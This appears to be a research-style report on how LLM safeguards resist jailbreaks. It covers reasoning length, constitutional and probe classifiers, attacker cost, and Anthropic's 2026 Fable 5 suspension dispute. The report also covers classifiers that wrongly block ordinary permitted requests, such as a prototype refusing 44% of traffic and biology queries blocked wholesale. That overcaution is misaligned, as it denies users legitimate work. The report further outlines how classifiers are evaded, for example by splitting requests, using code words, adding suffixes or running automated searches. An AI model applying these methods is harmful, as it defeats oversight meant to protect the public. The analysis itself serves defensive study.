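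Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. A prompt that made the model reason less raised the attack success rate, particularly on o1-mini. An operator could watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning was also a bad sign. At most settings, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops, which the researchers call "nerd sniping".

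Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Part of that difference may come from the choice of prompts, because those retried at the lowest level had all worked at a higher one, while those retried at the highest had worked only at lower ones.

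The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on whether the attacker can see it. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protected smaller open models, but that it reduced robustness when the attacker could read the intermediate steps. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves this, because attackers can sometimes extract it, and a model that uses tools while it reasons may act on a bad intermediate step.

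*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training. Extra reasoning therefore works better alongside adversarial training than in place of it.

Pressure over several turns also remains a problem. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models. Most did significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions still worked on all nine. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes cases in which a model's final answer no longer matched the conclusion of its reasoning. Longer reasoning made the first answers more accurate but also contributed to this failure under pressure.

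Longer reasoning also makes responses to harmless messages slower and more expensive, whereas operators pay for adversarial training only once. They may therefore prefer to reserve longer reasoning for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are needed to keep the classifiers from blocking whole subjects.

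A language model without safety training then writes prompts and replies for each category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, disguise them with known jailbreaks and invent new attacks. The researchers train classifiers on the results and on a large collection of harmless text. If a new danger appears, they can change the list of categories and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

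One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another reads the reply as the main model writes it, and after every token estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the reply. Because the output classifier doesn't need the complete text, users can read harmless replies as they are written.

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six.

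One report seemed at first to succeed on all ten, but a software fault had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. Such a fault would have helped a real attacker as much as a weakness in the classifier would.

The prototype in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. The researchers then built a version that needed less computation and blocked far fewer harmless requests, and tested it on synthetic jailbreaks. The classifiers reduced the share of these that got a harmful answer from 86% to 4.4%. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a statistically insignificant difference, and increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

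The 4.4% comes from a fixed test, and the human attackers spent their 3,000 hours on the stricter prototype. A public challenge in February 2025 provided better evidence about determined attackers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

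Anthropic points out that these participants had an advantage because an automatic judge told them which answers were good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, although it could normally investigate accounts that kept triggering them and respond to new attacks.

Simon Willison criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks on his blog, because a jailbreak that gets answers to only some of the questions also shows a gap in the defence. But Sharma and colleagues argue that a beginner would need reliable help with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting one at all $N$ steps is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps.

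But this calculation holds only if the attacker needs help with every step and can't retry. The partial jailbreaks matter because someone with relevant training may need only one missing answer.

### The second generation

The first classifiers judged the prompt and the reply separately. Attackers exploited this by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or getting the model to use innocent code words in its reply. To counter this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt and can use the prompt to interpret the code words.

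The exchange classifier increased the cost of running the safeguards by half, so the researchers split the work into two stages. A cheap first classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. A flag from the first stage doesn't block the user, so many false positives are acceptable there.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a score from values that the main model has already computed:

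$$p_t = \sigma\left(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\right)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of internal values at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. A probe on one open 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion. The researchers smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token does not stop a harmless reply.

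The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. This combination should make it rarer for both layers to fail on the same prompts. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe's scores matched a classifier's less closely than two classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also left fewer successful attacks than combining two classifiers, though the researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it.

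The table compares the four systems. A serious break is a jailbreak that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Compute is shown relative to the first generation's safeguards, and the last column gives the percentage of real traffic refused.

| System | Queries by testers | Serious breaks | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
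|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The reduction in computing is impressive. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to what the main model uses. It also reports 87% fewer refusals than the original system, but that compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. In the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

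The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because there were so few breaks. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable per query, the last test would still have about a 15% chance of finding one break or none. The researchers also changed half of the questions and the rewards between tests. These counts therefore don't establish that the final system is the most robust of the four, though it may well be.

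Testers found four universal jailbreaks against the first-generation system and one against the exchange classifier. In Anthropic's reward programme, they found none against the two later systems, but experts outside the programme found some against the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Automated attacks have since improved further. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced a method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the method got nearly all of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier.

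The models also kept almost all their ability under this attack, whereas earlier jailbreaks had often made their answers worse. Two of these that Cunningham and colleagues tested lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Defenders can no longer count on this loss of ability to limit the damage from a jailbreak.

### Robustness as cost to the attacker

Security engineers often describe a system's strength by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. By this measure, a defence is robust against a particular attacker if an attack takes more effort than the attacker can put in or thinks the gain is worth.

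Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the attacker's cost in arithmetic operations. Let $\lambda$ be the number of attempts allowed per request, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by then, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ the average computing used per request. The cost of reaching a success rate $\tau$ is

$$C_{@\tau} = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge \tau\right\}$$

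The table shows how much compute, in trillions of operations, each attack needs to reach a 50% success rate against three sizes of the open chat model Qwen2.5. PAIR rewrites the request after each failure, while the template attack disguises the request with a ready-made template chosen at random.

| Parameters | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
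| 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |

Attacking the largest model with GCG costs 20 times as much as attacking the smallest. The largest model also has 14 times as many parameters, so most of the increase is the cost of running a larger model, which the defender also pays for every user. A sensible attacker would use the templates anyway, and their cost rises less than threefold from the smallest model to the largest.

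Training that makes one attack harder can make another easier. Additional safety training on a version of Qwen3 lowered PAIR's success rate within ten attempts from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. In another family of models, the version trained only to imitate good replies took more effort to attack than the versions with further training.

These figures help compare models, but they are far too low to deter an attacker. A GCG run on 200 requests took three to ten hours on a single graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped each attack after ten steps, whereas Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500, so the figures don't show how much an attacker who ran more steps could achieve.

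For well-defended commercial systems, the better figures measure how many hours an expert needs to break them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. It took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. The institute still broke every system it tested.

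More capable models were hardly more resistant, so Davies attributes the improvement to work on safeguards rather than to greater capability. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends on who is attacking.

Anthropic's tests give similar figures. The four universal jailbreaks against the first-generation system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the finders' own estimates, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only serious break of the final system took 30 hours. These figures leave out the time spent by testers who failed. Testers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the final system to find that one break. This total is a better guide to how long an attacker without unusual skill or luck should expect to spend.

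But this is the cost of finding a method, and later users may pay much less. If finding it costs $F$, each use costs $c$, and people use it $n$ times in all, the average cost per use is

$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

If a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and is used 1,000 times, the search averages six minutes per use. Each use also takes some additional effort, $c$, which is close to zero for a jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste and higher for methods that don't transfer well. Suffixes that Ehghaghi and colleagues developed on one open model worked on only 15% of requests to another, so an attacker would have to do some of the work again.

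The defender can raise $c$ again by blocking a method once it becomes known. This gives an attacker a reason to keep a good jailbreak secret, which keeps $n$ small. Blocking individual prompts is less effective if the attacker has shared an automated method, because other people can use it to generate new ones. They still have to pay for computing and avoid losing their accounts while the program tests its attempts.

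An operator who relies on the published hours therefore also needs to know how quickly it can detect a shared method and block it.

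## How much failure a defence may have: the Fable 5 dispute of 2026

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn from all its users for more than two weeks because of one reported bypass of its safeguards. It was the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the public, and classifiers were meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic had said at the launch that some jailbreaks would get past these classifiers. The company and the US government disagreed about what should happen when one did.

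### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of the same model on June 9. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5 went to everyone else. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with false positives. The rate also varied widely between users. Anthropic later acknowledged that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked almost all biology queries at launch, so a biologist would have been blocked far more often than the average user.

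Fable 5 had done well in tests before its launch. In one, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to complete an offensive task and could go back and try something else whenever the classifiers blocked it. According to SC Media, the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, but no universal one.

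According to media reports collected by Nolan (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials two days after the release that Amazon researchers had got restricted information about cyberattacks out of the model. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version of the model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

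Accounts conflict about the hours before the order. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which would help explain the urgency. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

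The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but the announcement gave no figure for the increase.

### The safety margin

Defenders and attackers both search software for flaws, so a classifier often cannot distinguish their requests. After the redeployment, Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's cyber classifiers were supposed to distinguish.

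| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from some false positives |

The blocks in the last two rows come largely from the safety margin, which consists of probably harmless requests that the classifiers are designed to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

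A simplified example shows how a margin can also limit the damage from a jailbreak. Suppose that a classifier gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1, that harmful requests score at least 0.8, and that the software blocks everything from a threshold $t$ upwards. If a disguise lowers a request's score from $h$ to $h - \delta$, the software still blocks it as long as

$$\delta \le h - t$$

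With $t = 0.8$, even a slight disguise gets the least obvious harmful requests through, whereas with $t = 0.5$ the disguise has to lower their scores by more than 0.3. At $t = 0.5$, a disguise that lowers scores by 0.1 would unblock only requests that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, which are all within the margin.

Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak because it defeats the classifier but unblocks only requests that were very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks some specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most serious kind.

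The margin helps less if the attacker can lower the score as far as he likes. Two of the guards that Lee and colleagues attacked with targeted suffixes caught nothing, and no reasonable margin would have changed that. A margin is better suited to catching the classifier's ordinary mistakes and attackers' clumsy disguises.

The safeguards also interrupt legitimate users. If one session in a thousand involved an attempt at misuse, and the safeguards triggered in 5% of sessions, at least 98% of the sessions they interrupted would be harmless. Anthropic reduced the disruption by giving those users an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal. This is sensible for someone with a question about a lab result, but less useful to a security engineer who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 was not good enough.

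Fable 5's biology classifier flagged harmless requests partly because Anthropic launched the model early. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. Biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model dropped by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no comparison of how well the old and new versions resist jailbreaks.

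### What the bypass gave access to

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists for the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

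Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but there is some outside support for it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read the research paper at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had simply got the model to do routine defensive work. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the order, though Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper when they signed an open letter.

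Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This would be the most useful endorsement, since the Commerce Department issued the order, but only Anthropic's account of it is public.

If Moussouris is right that the reported technique is routine defensive work, the new classifier produces a false positive each time it blocks the technique, which is more than 99% of the time. She had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The block rate suggests that the behaviour can be fixed, at least for the reported technique, but the extra false positives in coding and debugging suggest that the patch did make the model worse for defenders.

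Her argument is weaker for the exploit demonstration. Anthropic puts exploit development in a category that Fable 5 should block, even though defenders also write code to prove that a flaw is real and that a patch works. The demonstration is therefore a failure by Anthropic's rules, but a minor one because Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration.

### Whether every jailbreak has to be fixed

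David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. On this view, a company may sell a model with a dangerous capability only while the safeguards on that capability work.

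There is a reasonable case for that position. When someone first reports a jailbreak, it may look narrow only because of what the finder happened to try. The same technique might unlock something much worse. Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to review the evidence, and caution in the meantime makes sense if the worst outcome is severe enough. Also, Sacks demanded a fix, and Anthropic eventually produced one.

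Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present. The evidence supports this claim, since the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested. Anthropic had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch the remaining ones by monitoring, for which it keeps customers' data for 30 days. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, every leading developer would have to stop releasing new ones.

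The government did not propose to treat every model this way, so the conclusion does not quite follow. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's capability. Future models above that level would have to go through the government before release. A strict rule for a few models would not halt the whole industry, though it would affect the leading companies more often as their models improved.

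If Mythos's unusual abilities justified the stricter rule, as the official reasoned, then it matters whether the bypass gave access to them. Anthropic's tests on weaker models suggest that it did not, which would weaken the government's case. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process with clear technical standards. It says that the June 12 letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

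Fixing the classifier may not have been the only way to end the dispute. Willison quotes a news report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking mentioned two options. One was a model that nobody could jailbreak, which might be impossible, according to the report. The other was a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", which has nothing to do with how robust a classifier is. However, one anonymous source is weak evidence.

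In June an outside AI researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had overcome only the model's conversational refusals, and that separate classifiers guarded against the most dangerous uses. The company said a true jailbreak would have to bypass those core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack.

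This is a narrower definition than Anthropic uses elsewhere. Its redeployment announcement lists training the model to decline dangerous requests among Fable 5's safety mechanisms, so getting past those refusals defeats one layer. Anthropic also counts minor jailbreaks as jailbreaks there, although they give no meaningful help with anything dangerous. Anthropic may well have been right that the claimed jailbreak was not serious, but saying so would have been a better answer than denying that it was a jailbreak.

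Disputes of this kind are hard to settle in public because publishing the evidence could help attackers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Anthropic had by then opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

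### Scoring a jailbreak

In June 2026 AI developers had no common scale for rating jailbreaks, as software security has for vulnerabilities. Anthropic therefore published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

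The level depends on four scores. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and reaches its maximum of 4 when the output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts. Breadth measures how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on, and is 0 if it works on only one vulnerability. Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is highest for a technique that is already public, and 0 for one that takes months of specialist work to find or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

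The scorer adds up the four numbers to get a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has produced a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, but may not lower it. But if capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's own examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, the attacker gains nothing, because every scanner already detects the flaw. Capability gain is 0, so the jailbreak is CJS-0 however easy it is to find or use. If the same jailbreak had led a model to Log4Shell before any other tool could find it, the level would have been higher, even though the model would have done the same thing.

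If, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the finding would presumably also be rated CJS-0. That rating would rest on a single comparison, which the company under scrutiny made itself. An independent body could repeat the comparison fairly cheaply, and a government that relied on the scale should probably require that.

The scale measures how much danger a jailbreak adds to what existing tools already allow, rather than the total danger. This makes sense for judging a single jailbreak, because blocking information that an attacker can get elsewhere achieves little. But the baseline rises whenever someone releases a powerful model with weak safeguards. A jailbreak's rating could then drop from high to informational even if no developer had fixed anything, and each developer could point to the others' models to excuse its own.

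Adding the scores also means that secrecy lowers a jailbreak's rating. A powerful, broad technique gets no points for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but full points as soon as someone publishes it. Reviewers can allow for this by raising the level in advance.

On June 30, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In July, one was announced without its details. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is a weaker statement, because a universal jailbreak that is secret or hard to use could score below critical. The September statement therefore neither confirms nor refutes the July claim.

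### What a 99% block rate shows

The 99% figure is the new classifier's success rate against one technique that its developers knew about and had trained it to stop. It is a good result for that purpose. Anthropic adds that when the technique does get through, the model's answer may be too vague to help an attacker, so the remaining cases are not all successful attacks.

Monitoring affects how much a classifier's remaining failures matter, because an operator can close an attacker's account after a few tries. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and about 18% in twenty. Closing accounts quickly therefore makes an attacker much less likely to get past the same classifier, unless they can easily open new accounts.

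None of this is strong evidence about unknown techniques. Suppose an attacker has three techniques that work 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. If the operator blocks the first almost completely, the attacker will switch to the second, and the chance of success drops only from 60% to 50%. Kanwat's retrained guard is a reason for caution, since it stopped nearly all new versions of one attack but failed against a search program that could adjust that attack.

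The searches for universal jailbreaks are better evidence, because the testers could try whatever they liked. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one every $\mu$ hours, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-T/\mu}$. This falls below 5% when

$$\mu < \frac{T}{\ln 20} \approx \frac{T}{3}$$

A 1,000-hour search that found nothing therefore makes it unlikely that these testers would have needed less than about 330 hours on average to succeed. That is a substantial barrier for one person, but ten equally skilled people could put in 330 hours in less than a week. Anthropic says that testing before the launch took thousands of hours, which would raise the 330-hour figure. But more skilled attackers might need much less time than the average bug bounty participant.

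### The safeguards on Fable 5.1 and 5.2

By September, Anthropic had stopped trying to block much of what the June bypass had exposed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new model lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers do more often than defenders because defenders usually have the source. In some cases the policy also permits inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but it doesn't permit working exploits. This is close to Moussouris's position in June, and it makes the suspension look harder to justify in hindsight.

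Fable 5.1 produced significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because of Fable 5.1's stronger cyber abilities. A wider margin is compatible with the drop in false positives, since a developer can narrow the list of forbidden tasks and still be cautious about requests near the new boundary.

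The classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's fixed test, so that test cannot measure further improvement. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker, which had up to 400 calls per session. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, both dual-use.

Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. By the same calculation as before, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak rules out only an average time to find one below about 25 hours.

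The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows. In four of those ten sessions, the testers eventually got a working exploit with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1, but it doesn't present this as a test result. If that expectation is wrong, a classifier could judge each request correctly and the system would still have helped an attacker.

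Anthropic kept the same division in November. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, likewise describes the safeguards as the only difference between the two versions. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded. Through verification, the company learns who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system in question, which no classifier can reliably determine from a prompt. But verified accounts also become a new target, because an attacker who steals one may not need a jailbreak.
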